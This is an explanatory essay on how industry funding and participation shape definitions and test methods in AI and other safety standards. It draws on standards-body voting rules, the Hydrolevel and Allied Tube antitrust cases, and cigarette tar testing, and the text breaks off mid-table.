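# Industry Funding and Influence over Technical Definitions in AI Safety Standards

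## How standards bodies write definitions and count votes

A technical standard is a published document of agreed requirements, methods or terms. Standards set the dimensions of shipping containers and the way laboratories measure noise. A growing number deal with artificial intelligence, including what counts as an "AI system", what "risk" means and how to test a model before release. Standards bodies, the organisations that draft and approve these documents, are mostly private associations. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work worldwide. CEN, CENELEC and ETSI cover Europe, with ETSI specialising in telecommunications and digital technology. IEEE, an association of engineers, and consortia set up by companies also write standards.

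The companies that will have to meet a standard often pay for its development, supply the people who write it and vote on the result. This matters in AI safety because a single definition can determine which systems a rule covers.

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, observe that almost every government effort to regulate AI so far has relied on outside standard-setters, because legislatures struggle to translate legal aims into technical requirements. They call the result a "democratic deficit", since private parties whom voters cannot remove make a choice about values when they decide how much risk to accept in return for efficiency. Clark works at Anthropic, an AI developer, and the article argues for a rival scheme of licensed private regulators, so it is partly advocacy. Hennessy and Mügge (2026), in *European standardization in flux*, describe the European Commission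 as having strong reasons both to delegate technical rules and to keep control of them. They find that the Commission has plenty of ways to intervene, but that using them might damage the legitimacy of European standardisation.

### Where a definition sits

In ISO and IEC documents, Clause 1 gives the scope and Clause 3 lists terms and definitions. A definition must not contain a requirement, so the definition of "risk" cannot also set how much risk is too much. Later clauses do that by prescribing a test method or setting a threshold.

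A hypothetical standard for quiet lawnmowers might define a quiet mower in its terms clause, Clause 3, as one that does not disturb people nearby, and nobody would object. The test method then specifies where the microphone stands and whether the blade is cutting wet grass or spinning freely, and the threshold sets the number of decibels. A manufacturer whose mower is loud only under load benefits greatly if the blade spins freely during the test, even though the definition is unchanged. In an AI standard, the equivalent choices are which prompts a tester sends to a model, how many attempts the tester makes, and what share of bad answers counts as a failure.

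The *operative definition* is therefore the useful one to track. It is the wording, test method or threshold that determines in practice what a term covers. Sometimes this is the entry in the terms clause, but often it is an annex that few people outside the committee read.

### How a voluntary text becomes binding

Publishing a standard does not oblige anyone to follow it. The most direct way to make it binding is for a law to name it, which turns its contents into legal duties. A contract can do the same between two parties, as when a hospital buys software only from suppliers certified as conforming to an ISO standard.

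The European Union uses a softer mechanism, in which the Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a *harmonised standard* in support of a law. Once the EU's Official Journal cites that standard, anyone who follows it gets a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that authorities treat the product as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may still prove compliance another way, but few want to build their own case. The EU AI Act uses this mechanism for high-risk AI systems, meaning systems in listed uses or products that must meet the Act's main safety requirements. If harmonised standards are missing or deficient, the Commission can adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications.

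Under the current rules of CEN-CENELEC (2026), national members must give a new European standard the status of a national one and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. A country therefore cannot keep its own standard definition of a term if it conflicts with the European one. From the day a project starts, a "standstill" also bars members from publishing competing national texts.

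Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments are supposed to use international standards as a basis for their own technical regulations. Wording that an ISO committee agrees on can therefore enter the law of a country whose delegates never attended a meeting.

### Who holds the votes

Standards bodies distribute votes in four main ways: by country, by individual, by company, and by weights tied to members' fees. The table gives current approval rules for the bodies that matter most to AI law. The rules come from CEN-CENELEC, ETSI (2026) and ISO/IEC (2026), whose new directives are the first set of procedures common to both organisations. Rossi (2026), in *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*, told national members that those directives took effect on 5 October 2026. None of these bodies counts abstentions.

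| Document | Who votes | Weight of each vote | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO or IEC international standard | National bodies | One each | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| CEN European standard | National bodies | One each, plus a population test | 55% of votes, from countries with 65% of the population of those voting |
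| CENELEC European standard | National bodies | 3 to 29, by country | A simple majority of votes, and 71% of weighted votes |
| ETSI European standard | National bodies | 3 to 29, by country | 71% of weighted votes |
| ETSI's own standards and guides | Member organisations | 3 to 29, mostly by turnover or GDP | 71% of weighted votes |

ISO and IEC vote by country, with each national standards body sending a delegation and casting its country's vote. Companies have no vote, but they can try to influence one through the national committee that decides the country's position. A multinational with offices in six countries can seek a seat on six such committees. ISO and IEC make each national body responsible for taking account of all relevant interests in its country, but let it decide how.

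CEN and CENELEC also vote by country, but larger countries' votes carry more weight. To comply with a 2022 EU regulation, they count votes twice on standards that the Commission has requested. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy*, one count includes all members and the other includes only members from the European Economic Area (EEA), which excludes the United Kingdom, Türkiye, Switzerland and Serbia, among others. If the EEA count succeeds, the standard passes regardless of how the other members vote. If only the count of all members succeeds, the draft goes to the Technical Board, and if the board can't reach consensus, the EEA members decide by weighted vote.

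The weights make some national committees far more valuable than others. On CEN's 2026 population figures, with every EEA member voting, Germany and France together hold 33.3% of the EEA population, just short of the share needed to defeat a draft at the EEA count. Adding Austria brings the share to 35.3%, which is enough. A company that wants to block a particular wording would gain more from a persuasive representative on the German committee than from seats in several small countries.

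Many IEEE groups count votes by individual, with one vote for each qualifying person. Members are supposed to use their own professional judgement, but an employer that sends five engineers may end up with five sympathetic votes. Partly for this reason, balance rules cap the share of seats or votes that one type of interest may hold.

Consortia count votes by company. They usually sell membership in tiers and reserve voting rights or board seats for the more expensive tiers. Representatives openly vote on behalf of their companies. Under Ecma International's *Ecma Rules* (2024), for instance, each company member appoints an officer or executive with full authority to commit the company on every item on the General Assembly's agenda.

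**By fee-linked weight.** For its own standards and guides, ETSI classes each company by its worldwide turnover in electronic communications, and the class sets both its fee and its number of votes. A company with a turnover above €8 billion has 29 votes, while one in the lowest class, with up to €135 million, has 4. Small firms, universities and associations pay flat fees and have 3 votes each, so it takes ten universities to outvote one company in the top class. A company cannot buy a higher class, and all the subsidiaries of one group share a single vote. Even so, if members cast 400 weighted votes in all, five top-class companies can block a text, though four fall just short.

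Companies have no vote on the ETSI standards that bear most directly on EU law. ETSI decides European standards by national vote, and only officially recognised national standardisation bodies may vote on those the Commission has requested. Even then, a country may vote only if its government or standards body has paid ETSI a contribution scaled to national income.

### One ballot, counted

The ISO rule has two tests, each applied to a different group of voters. *Participating members*, or P-members, are countries that have agreed to work actively in a committee and to vote. All other national bodies may also vote on the last two drafts, but only P-members' votes count towards the two-thirds majority.

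Suppose a committee with 35 P-members ballots a draft that defines "AI incident". Five abstain. Of the remaining 30, 21 vote yes and 9 vote no, which is 70% in favour and clears the first test. Twenty countries outside the active membership also vote, 16 for and 4 against. Of the 50 votes in total, 13 (26%) are negative, so the draft fails by one vote.

ISO/IEC disregards negative votes that come without technical comments. If one of the nine P-members voting no gave no technical reasons, the total would drop to 49 votes and the negatives to 12, or 24.5%, and the draft would pass. It would also pass with all nine objections counted if three more countries voted yes, even if they had never attended a meeting.

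There are therefore three easy ways to try to change a close result: persuade an opponent to abstain, bring in countries that had not planned to vote, or hope that an objector fills in the form incorrectly. The choice of lead committee can matter too, because when several committees write a standard together, only the lead committee's P-members count towards the two-thirds majority, as JSA, the Japanese standards association, explained to its members in 2026.

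### From first draft to publication

Most of the wording is settled long before anyone votes. The same invented definition of "AI incident" illustrates where this happens and what it costs to take part.

A standard begins with a proposal from a national body or from certain outside organisations with official liaison status. The proposer nominates a project leader and must make every effort to supply a first working draft. Suppose two employees of a large AI developer spend a month writing that draft, and it covers only events that cause physical injury. A national body likes the draft and submits it. This is the first point at which industry money influences the process, since the developer has paid for a draft that the committee receives for free. Anyone who thinks that fraud or a data leak should count now has to argue for an amendment. The committee accepts the project if two-thirds of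 the P-members voting agree and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, promise to provide experts.

A working group then develops the draft. Countries appoint its experts, who act in a personal capacity and do not represent the country. Their employers generally keep paying their salaries and cover their travel. ISO/IEC includes travel and the value of experts' time in the "total cost" of a standard, along with national bodies' direct spending and the Geneva offices, which those bodies' dues mainly fund. The expense of taking part is trivial for a large company, but a consumer group or university researcher has to find the money and time, and attending remotely saves the airfare but still takes time. Industry can also take part through manufacturers' associations and industrial consortia, which can qualify as liaisons and join the drafting without a vote.

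Companies can also hire the expertise. ETSI has a membership category for consultancies, which vote like other members. A membership list that names a consultancy does not show who its clients are.

Next the draft goes to the whole committee for at least eight weeks of comments, and the committee must respond to every one. At this stage the draft needs *consensus*, which in standards work means general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without sustained opposition on important points from any important part of the interests concerned. The chair and the committee's other officers judge whether consensus exists and decide, case by case, which interests count as "concerned". If they consider an objector unimportant, the objection is only recorded in the minutes. Even an important group cannot veto the draft through sustained opposition, but objectors can appeal.

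Each committee's secretariat has some quiet influence. It nominates the chair, prepares the committee drafts, compiles the comments and proposes what to do next. One national body runs the secretariat and must guarantee its resources, and some national bodies raise the money from the industries concerned. ISO/IEC requires both the chair and the secretariat to set aside any national position, but the directives contain no equally plain instruction about the positions of the secretariat's funders.

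National bodies vote only after the working group has written a draft. They have 12 weeks to vote on the enquiry draft, and the working group can still make technical changes in response. They then have six weeks to vote on the final draft, when the group can no longer make such changes. A critic who arrives at that stage may vote no with reasons but cannot negotiate the wording. ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached the final ballot within 36 months, with one extension of up to a year, so an opponent who wants no standard at all may be able to block it just by prolonging the argument.

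CEN runs a similar sequence, with a 12-week enquiry and an eight-week formal vote, but it is cutting back the second step. According to CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process*, CEN will by default publish standards directly after a successful enquiry, and will hold a formal vote only if the committee makes technical changes. CEN is phasing in these reforms from the last quarter of 2026. Skipping the formal vote will save months, but it will also give a thinly staffed organisation one ballot instead of two in which to notice a bad definition.

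### Telling capture from expertise

None of this makes company participation improper. The engineers who build AI systems know which quantities they can measure and which tests give inconsistent results, and a committee without them may well write a definition that no laboratory can apply. The concern is *definitional capture*, the shaping of an operative definition to serve those it binds at the expense of the standard's stated purpose. The difficulty is that a single comment from an employee can both offer expertise and contribute to capture. For example, an objection that a test is unreliable may be true and may also save the employee's company a lot of money.

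*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei and colleagues, is an early statement of the concern about industry influence in AI. They interviewed 17 AI policy experts, 15 of whom named agenda-setting as a channel of that influence. Such interviews record what informed people worry about, but they cannot establish that a company changed a given clause. Establishing that requires examining drafts, ballots and minutes with five questions in mind.

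1. **Did a sponsor gain from one wording?** The gain should be specific: a product that stays on the market, a duty that falls on somebody else. A general liking for light regulation is too vague to test.
2. **Did it have access?** Seats, votes, a project leader on its payroll, a funded secretariat or a supplied first draft all qualify, and membership lists and meeting records can document them.
3. **Did the wording move its way?** This takes at least two dated versions, or a company submission to set beside the final text. If the favourable wording was there from the start, it matters who wrote the first draft.
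4. **Was a credible alternative available?** Somebody must have proposed, or another body must already have used, a workable definition that served the stated purpose better. If every practicable test favoured the sponsor, expertise explains the result as well as capture does.
5. **What followed?** A skewed definition that no law, court or buyer ever relied on did little harm. One that kept a dangerous product on sale did a lot.

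Showing only that a company stood to gain and had access proves almost nothing, because this is true of nearly every company on nearly every committee. A change to the text in a company's favor adds considerable evidence, but companies also win arguments because they are right. The fourth question is the most useful for distinguishing influence from merit. It is usually also the hardest to answer, because a committee that rejects an alternative has little reason to publish it.

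## Boiler cutoffs and electrical conduit in the US Supreme Court

Committees seldom publish the wordings they rejected, and companies seldom explain publicly why they opposed one, but a lawsuit can force them to disclose both. Two American antitrust cases of the 1980s, one over boilers and one over electrical wiring, produced letters, a company memo, sworn testimony and jury findings. A company's allies controlled the official interpretation of a clause in the boiler case without changing its wording, while a group of companies changed the outcome of a vote in the wiring case.

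Both claimants sued under the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A private claimant who wins normally recovers treble damages, or three times the loss.

### A letter about clause HG-605

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) is a non-profit body that had over 90,000 members when the Supreme Court heard the case. Forty-six states had adopted its Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code. In *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp*, Justice Harry Blackmun (1982) described how a competitor of Hydrolevel used one clause of the code as a sales argument.

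A boiler that runs low on water can overheat or explode. Clause HG-605 therefore required an automatic device to cut off the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass, the window that shows the water level. For decades, McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for these devices with a floating bulb that sank with the water. Hydrolevel, a small newcomer, sold a fixed probe with a short time delay. Boiling water surges and bubbles, so without the delay the probe would have cut off the fuel whenever the surface briefly dipped. In early 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, an M&M customer for several years, switched to Hydrolevel.

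John James, a vice president of M&M, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that drafted, revised and interpreted this part of the code. The subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, worked for a boiler insurer controlled by ITT, a conglomerate that bought M&M within the year. James and other M&M officials met Hardin and decided to ask ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay satisfied HG-605. James and Hardin helped draft the inquiry, wording it to draw a negative answer.

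The letter went out under another M&M executive's name. W. Bradford Hoyt, the ASME employee who handled such inquiries, followed routine and passed it to the subcommittee's chairman, Hardin. ASME's procedures let a chairman reply without consulting the subcommittee if he treated the reply as "unofficial", so Hardin could answer a question he had helped to write. Hoyt signed the answer without checking it and sent it on ASME stationery on 29 April 1971.

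Hardin wrote that HG-605 required the cutoff to work "immediately and positively" once the water reached the lowest visible point. He added that a time delay gave "no positive assurance" that the water would not fall to a dangerous level in the meantime. The appeals court later found the flaw in this safety argument against Hydrolevel's probe. Whether a delay is dangerous depends on how high the probe is mounted, which Hardin's reply did not mention. If the water drops one centimetre during the delay and the probe is two centimetres above the lowest visible point, the fuel stops while the water is still one centimetre above that point.

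M&M instructed its salesmen to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the ASME code. Hydrolevel learned of the reply months later from a former customer, and in March 1972 it demanded that ASME send a correction to everyone who might have received the reply. The subcommittee, which James now chaired, voted to confirm Hardin's first paragraph. In June, more than thirteen months after the first reply, the full committee told Hydrolevel that it confirmed the intent of the original letter but that the code had "no intent" to prohibit time delays. At James's suggestion it added a warning that the fuel must still stop before the water fell out of sight, which was a fair statement of the clause.

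Customers remained wary. After the *Wall Street Journal* reported the story in 1974, ASME investigated and concluded that its officials had acted properly, without discovering that James had been involved in the original inquiry. His role came out only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in March 1975. Hydrolevel sued within months. Before the trial, it sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

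The clearest evidence of intent is a November 1973 memo in which an M&M executive recommended keeping James on. The executive credited much of the company's success to James's talent for getting code-writing committees to "'legislate' in favor of M&M products", called this a "planned strategy", and cited a market share of more than 70%.

### Why the engineers' society was liable

ITT's two companies settled, M&M for $725,000 and the insurer for $75,000. ASME went to trial alone and lost, and the Supreme Court upheld its liability by six votes to three.

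The majority relied on *apparent authority*, a rule under which an organisation is liable for what people say when their position makes it look official. Customers took Hardin's reply seriously because it came from ASME. The society argued that it should be liable only if it had approved the conduct, or only if its officers had meant to benefit it. Blackmun rejected the first rule because a society could escape liability by staying ignorant of what its officers were doing. He rejected the second because a competitor suffers the same harm whomever the officer meant to help. Chief Justice Burger agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the jury had found that ASME ratified or adopted the conduct.

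The Court limited its ruling by noting that it was not judging a good-faith interpretation reasonably supported by health or safety considerations. A committee that honestly concludes that a product is dangerous is in a different position from Hardin.

Justice Powell, dissenting with Justices White and Rehnquist, considered ASME as much a victim of the scheme as Hydrolevel. The trial court had entered a judgment of about $7.5 million against ASME, more than nine times what the two companies paid, but the appeals court ordered a new calculation. Powell argued that no procedure could stop a volunteer intent on fraud. He also feared that ASME, which received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, would stop answering them.

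ASME began publishing all written technical inquiries and its replies, and it corrected a few of the replies after review. If it had published them in 1971, Hydrolevel could have read Hardin's letter itself and challenged it sooner. But publication would not have revealed who drafted the question, so Powell was partly right.

### 394 votes to 390

The transcript of the U.S. Supreme Court oral argument in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) contains both sides' accounts of the wiring case. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private body, revises its National Electrical Code every three years. Twenty-six states had adopted the code word for word and another 19 with amendments. In the *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, filed in the appeals court in 1986, government lawyers Ginsburg, Cannon and colleagues noted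 that private laboratories also used the code to decide which products to label as safe.

In 1978 Carlon, a subsidiary of Indian Head, asked the NFPA to add an article permitting its flexible plastic tubing. The tubing carries wires through walls and floors and competes with steel conduit. The responsible panel first rejected it, then approved it in December 1979. The decision went to the members at the annual meeting in Boston in May 1980.

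The NFPA had 31,500 members, and any who had belonged for at least 30 days could vote if they attended the meeting. Allied Tube & Conduit, which made steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to sign up new members in time to vote. Allied paid the dues and expenses of 155 people, including executives, sales agents and the wife of a sales director. The steel group had about 230 votes. Carlon's proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

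If the 230 recruits had not voted and everyone else had voted as they did, the proposal would have passed by 390 to 164, with 70% in favour. If only the 155 recruited by Allied had not voted, it would have passed by 390 to 239. Five fewer opposing votes would have passed it by 390 to 389.

Indian Head's counsel, Fredric Yerman, conceded to the U.S. Supreme Court that there would probably have been no lawsuit if Allied had brought ten people and could show that it usually brought five. Yet those five extra votes would have decided the outcome. Yerman objected to the scale of the recruitment and to voters who knew nothing about the product, but he could not name a number at which recruitment became unlawful.

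Yerman could not point to a broken rule either. The NFPA openly allowed interested members to choose representatives and tell them how to vote, and the jury found that Allied had obeyed the rules but had "subverted" the consensus process. Yerman relied on an unwritten understanding that no commercial interest should dominate a meeting. Chief Justice Rehnquist objected that every such dispute would then have to go to a jury, because the answer would always be a matter of degree.

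The steel companies had a better safety argument than M&M. Both lower courts accepted that there was scientific evidence that the plastic was hazardous in a fire. According to Justice Scalia, the jury found that the companies truly believed the tubing was unsafe, although Allied also conceded a commercial motive. Carlon appealed to both the NFPA's Standards Council and its board, and lost, in what the jury called a "full and effective appeal". The board then refused a temporary amendment, partly because of unresolved doubts about safety. The NFPA allowed the tubing in its 1984 code, but only in buildings of up to three storeys, and dropped that limit in 1987.

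### Why the vote was not a petition

The jury awarded Carlon $3.8 million, which trebling would raise to $11.4 million. The trial judge set the verdict aside because of *Noerr*, a 1961 case in which railroads had run a deceptive publicity campaign to win laws that would hurt the trucking industry. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not cover attempts to influence legislation, partly to protect the constitutional right to petition the government. Allied's counsel, Marvin Frankel, argued that the electrical code went straight into law, so packing the meeting was a form of lobbying.

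The appeals court reinstated the verdict in an opinion by Judge Lumbard. The Supreme Court agreed, seven to two, with Justices White and O'Connor dissenting, according to Ballotpedia's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc*.

The case depended on where the decision was made and how it caused harm. NFPA members were private parties, many with money at stake, and voters could not remove them. Exclusion from the code could also cost Carlon sales without any action by a legislature, because laboratories and the industry relied on the code. According to LexPlug's case summary, *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc*, the Court held that *Noerr* does not protect an economically interested party when the private decision itself causes the harm, even if governments widely adopt the standard.

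The Court was suspicious of private standards because an agreement on a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make or buy certain products, according to passages from the opinion in the House Judiciary Committee's *Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2003* (2003). The Court held that such an agreement can still help competition if it is based on "the merits of objective expert judgments" and procedures keep members with an economic interest from biasing the process.

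When one Justice asked whether *Noerr* would protect the steel companies if they had lobbied the NFPA into giving them a veto over changes to the code, Frankel did not argue that it would. He said his own case was different because the NFPA's higher bodies could overturn the members' vote. At the meeting itself, however, 230 instructed votes had much the same effect as a veto.

The companies could still have argued their case. Yerman accepted that competitors may speak at meetings and publish a joint pamphlet, and Ginsburg and colleagues wrote that presenting accurate safety information would generally be lawful. They also noted that Allied had taken the opposite position in an earlier Illinois lawsuit, arguing that *Noerr* did not cover the NFPA.

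Yerman said the damages covered only sales lost where the code was not law, but Frankel replied that Carlon's expert had never separated those losses from the rest. The distinction matters because Carlon did not claim compensation for losses caused by a government's own decision to adopt the code.

Justice White, dissenting, would have applied *Noerr* because governments adopted the code so routinely. He feared that liability would discourage frank discussion of product safety in bodies like the NFPA. Two weeks after the decision, the Supreme Court told a lower court to reconsider a similar case, *Sessions Tank Liners, Inc. v. Joor Manufacturing, Inc.* (1988), in light of *Allied Tube*. By Yerman's account, the argument for protection was stronger in *Sessions* because all the voters were government officials and the only injury came from state action.

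### The five questions applied

| Question | Boiler clause | Conduit vote |
|---|---|---|
| Did a sponsor gain? | M&M could discredit a new competitor | Steel companies kept out a competing material |
| Did it have access? | Two committee officers helped write the inquiry, and one wrote the reply | Steel companies brought about 230 voters |
| Did the wording move? | The clause stayed the same, but its official reading turned against time delays | Members rejected an article that the panel had approved |
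| Was there a credible alternative? | Judge a cutoff by the water level at which the fuel stops | Approve the tubing, perhaps with a height limit |
| What followed? | Hydrolevel lost business and sold its assets for salvage | Carlon's tubing stayed out of the code until 1984 |

The evidence of definitional capture is stronger in the boiler case, mainly because of the fourth question. The alternative reading was simple and served safety just as well, and ASME's committee accepted it after Hydrolevel complained. In the conduit case, the evidence of control over the vote is very strong, but the evidence that the vote produced a worse standard is mixed. The jury found that the vote was a substantial factor in the exclusion, but that it "did not effectively determine" the code's content, given the appeals that followed.

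Controlling an interpretation also cost far less than controlling a ballot. M&M needed only a friendly chairman and a letter, while the steel companies had to find, pay for and transport enough people to win the vote. James's part in the inquiry stayed hidden for almost four years, whereas the conduit vote happened in front of everyone it affected. An interpretation is easier to reverse than a vote because a committee can correct it at any time, but the correction may never reach the customers who heard the original. A company that lost a vote on the definition of "AI incident" could try M&M's approach and ask a friendly committee officer whether the definition covers a particular kind of failure.

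### What Congress changed in 2004

After *Hydrolevel*, a standards body could owe treble damages for a volunteer's dishonesty. The House Judiciary Committee also cited a later suit against the standards body ASTM. The Environmental Protection Agency had asked ASTM for additional ways to inspect underground storage tanks, and opponents of the resulting standard sued after taking part in the process for six years. The parties settled in 2002 on sealed terms. The committee heard three witnesses on a bill to reduce standards bodies' legal exposure, and all three supported it. They included the president of the NFPA and a vice president of the American National Standards Institute.

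President Bush signed the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act on 22 June 2004. The text in the Congressional Record (2004) made three changes for standards bodies:

- Courts must apply the *rule of reason*, weighing an activity's effects on competition before condemning it. This provision remains in the U.S. Code, but it changed little, since courts already judged standard-setting this way.
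- A body that notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission of its activities owes only actual damages if it loses.
- The side that substantially prevails can recover its legal fees in some circumstances.

The Federal Trade Commission explains that the first and third protections apply automatically, while the limit on damages depends on the notification. The Act covers interpreting a standard as well as writing one, so it would cover a letter like Hardin's. It doesn't cover price-fixing or dividing up markets. To qualify, a body must have procedures for openness, balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. A body that let a single industry pack its meetings might therefore have trouble qualifying.

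Companies that take part in standard-setting get none of these benefits. If the boiler case arose today and Hydrolevel proved a loss of $1 million, ASME would owe at most $1 million in damages, provided it had filed a notification covering the activity. M&M could still owe $3 million. The law firm Venable (2004) reported significant criticism of the Act for leaving participants unprotected. But the exclusion makes sense as a safeguard against capture, because it keeps the heaviest penalty on the company that stands to gain.

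The incentive that mattered most to Blackmun was the society's own incentive to prevent abuse, because he thought it was best placed to do so. The Act weakens that incentive. Congress declared that standards bodies "do not stand to benefit" from antitrust violations in their committees, which is close to Powell's view in dissent. Blackmun had pointed out that ASME did benefit from its codes, through fees, prestige and influence.

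The Act and the two judgments offer little help when a definition suits the whole industry. Hydrolevel and Carlon could sue because they had lost sales to competitors and could quantify the loss. If every large AI developer backed a definition of "AI incident" that left out fraud, the definition might exclude no one's product. The people harmed would be victims of fraud, who would struggle to show the injury to competition that an antitrust claim requires.

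## Cigarette tar and the test method behind the number

The official tar measurement produced low figures for almost all cigarette makers, so unlike Hydrolevel and Carlon, they had little reason to sue their competitors over a standard. Much of the evidence of how they shaped the test method comes from internal company papers that became public when tobacco companies settled US lawsuits.

### How a machine smokes a cigarette

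A smoking machine draws smoke through a pad that traps the particles. A laboratory weighs what the pad caught and subtracts the water and nicotine. The remainder, in milligrams per cigarette, is the "tar yield". The figure depends on how the machine puffs, much as an AI benchmark score depends on which prompts the test uses.

Under the ISO regime, the machine takes a 35 ml puff lasting two seconds, once a minute. It stops 3 mm short of the paper band around the filter and leaves any ventilation holes open, according to *Evaluation of an online, real-time, soft-photon ionisation time-of-flight mass spectrometer*.

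Manufacturers put ventilation holes in the filter, which let in fresh air that dilutes the smoke. The holes stay open in the machine. But smokers often cover them with their lips or fingers, according to *What exactly do cigarette smokers inhale?* (2023), a report by the Dutch public health institute RIVM. Smokers also take larger and more frequent puffs than the machine does.

Canadian authorities modified the ISO method to account for both habits, and the result became known as the Canadian Intense regime. ISO published its own intense regime in 2018. *Analysis of six aromatic amines in the mainstream smoke of tobacco products* gives the ISO regime's settings, which match the Canadian ones.

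| | ISO regime | Intense regime |
|---|---|---|
| Puff volume | 35 ml | 55 ml |
| Puff duration | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| One puff every | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Vent holes | Open | Fully blocked |
| Volume drawn in ten minutes | 350 ml | 1,100 ml |

The intense machine draws about 3.1 times as much in ten minutes, but the difference in smoke can be much larger because part of the 350 ml is fresh air. If the vents supply four-fifths of each puff, only 70 ml comes through the burning tobacco, and the intense machine draws almost 16 times as much smoke. This overstates the gap somewhat, since a cigarette burns out sooner when the machine puffs harder. Even so, a manufacturer can greatly lower the official tar yield by adding holes, without changing the tobacco.

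Dutch measurements support this. RIVM (2023) compared the ISO tar yields that manufacturers had declared for 100 brands with its own 2018 results under the intense Canadian regime. The median brand yielded 3.1 times as much tar in the Canadian test as its manufacturer had declared. The ratios ranged from 2.3 to 26.1, with the highest for Marlboro Prime, which had a declared yield of 1 mg.

Caballero Plain and Mantano Plain had ratios of 2.4 and 2.3. "Plain" is the trade's word for unfiltered, so neither has vents to block, and harder puffing alone must explain their increase. Most of the extra tar from Marlboro Prime must therefore come from blocking its vents. RIVM also attributed the lowest ISO figures mainly to heavily ventilated filters.

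### Who wrote the test

The US Federal Trade Commission, a government agency, specified the first official smoking-machine method in 1966, according to *The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology* (Baker, 2014). CORESTA, a research body dominated by tobacco companies and state tobacco monopolies, published a similar method in 1969. Several countries developed slightly different versions, which ISO harmonised in 1991.

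The ISO committee responsible, technical committee 126, dates from 1968. The internal papers mainly concern its relationship with CORESTA. In 1993 J. B. Boder, a research employee at Philip Morris Europe, wrote to a senior manager, Manuel Bourlas, that the industry controlled CORESTA completely and made up about 80% of the ISO committee. Boder advised doing the technical work in CORESTA and then getting ISO to endorse it.

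Other records support Boder's account. Of the 52 people at the committee's 1995 plenary meeting, only seven identified themselves as representing a national standards body, and two more came from the secretariat, which the German standards body DIN provided. The other 43 may not all have worked for tobacco companies, but it seems likely that most did. P. I. Adams, who chaired the committee around 2000, had worked for Imperial Tobacco and reportedly invented a type of ventilated filter.

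CORESTA also tried to control when outsiders could take part. In 1996 government laboratories and the British standards body pressed for a say in the smoking methods. CORESTA's minutes from that year describe a plan for its members to settle the method for roll-your-own tobacco first and invite government laboratories later to help validate it. By then the laboratories could check whether the test gave repeatable results but could no longer easily question what it measured.

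The most damaging paper is a 1993 memo by Bourlas about a change in the test method. It describes how Philip Morris saw in 1988 that the European Community would limit tar to 15 mg per cigarette, and put together a team covering 23 markets to harmonise the test procedures. The new ISO method lowered readings by about 1 mg at the 16 mg level. The measured tar of Marlboro cigarettes sold in Europe fell from about 15.5 mg to about 14.5 mg, which brought them below the limit, although "no product change ever took place".

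This evidence is unusually direct because the company itself described its motive, its effort, the change in the method and the benefit to its product. But it is one company's account of its own success, and managers have reasons to exaggerate what they achieved.

Baker replied in 2001 to Bialous and Yach, who had used the internal papers to argue in the journal *Tobacco Control* that the industry in effect set the ISO methods. Baker, whose paper was published by a tobacco research institute, accused them of relying on a few selective quotations. He pointed out that tar yields had differed by about 10% between national methods, and that CORESTA had run many comparisons between laboratories before ISO adopted a common method. A shift of 1 mg in 15.5 mg is about 6%, well within that range. Harmonisation was bound to lower some countries' readings and may have been worthwhile in itself, but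 Baker's explanation does not remove the motive that Bourlas described.

Baker's better argument is that the industry did not invent the gentle, fixed puffing routine, because a government agency had specified a similar method first. The papers establish that companies dominated the committee's membership and supplied its technical drafts, and that at least one company worked for a change that helped it. They contain much less about money. CORESTA's members evidently supported its work, but the papers do not show who paid for a particular standard, or that a national body voted for a text because a tobacco company told it to. The claim that the industry kept vents open in the ISO test to protect its low readings is an inference, though a reasonable one.

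### A quarrel between two cigarette makers

A dispute in the 1980s strengthens that inference. British American Tobacco (BAT) sold a cigarette called Barclay as an "ultra-light" with 1 mg of tar. Its filter had channels along the outside. The test machine left them open, but a smoker's lips partly closed them. With the channels blocked, the cigarette yielded about 5 mg of tar.

Philip Morris complained that the standard test did not suit Barclay's channelled filter. BAT replied that all ventilated cigarettes delivered more tar to people than to machines, and that Barclay differed only in degree. The two companies argued the point at ISO meetings in Paris, Turkey and China. In 1989 they agreed that CORESTA would develop a new method for channelled filters without changing the measurements for conventional ones, and Philip Morris agreed to end its litigation over Barclay.

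BAT's reply was correct, and it also applied to Philip Morris's cigarettes, so both companies knew that the test understated what smokers could get from a ventilated cigarette. A competitor's complaint led to work on a fix for the one design with an extra advantage. Smokers had a reason to press for a test that would raise everyone's figures, but they were not at the meetings, and neither company had a reason to do so.

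### Testing the ranking defence

Defenders of the ISO method say that it was meant to compare brands, not to measure what people inhale. People smoke differently from one another and from one cigarette to the next, but a fixed routine tests every brand the same way. Baker notes that the Federal Trade Commission stated this purpose in 1967 and that industry and government scientists have repeated it since. Critics generally accept that this was the intention.

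If the defence is right, brands with low ISO readings should also have low readings when the machine blocks the vents and puffs harder. In RIVM's figures from the 2018 tests, the four brands with a declared yield of exactly 1 mg averaged 17.1 mg of tar in the intense test, and the 28 brands declared at exactly 10 mg averaged 28.6 mg. The 10 mg brands still produced more tar on average, but about 1.7 times as much rather than ten times.

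Individual brands fare worse. The table uses pairs from RIVM's 2018 tests and from a second round it published in 2023.

| Brand | Tests | Declared tar, ISO | Measured tar, intense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro Prime | 2018 | 1.0 mg | 26.1 mg |
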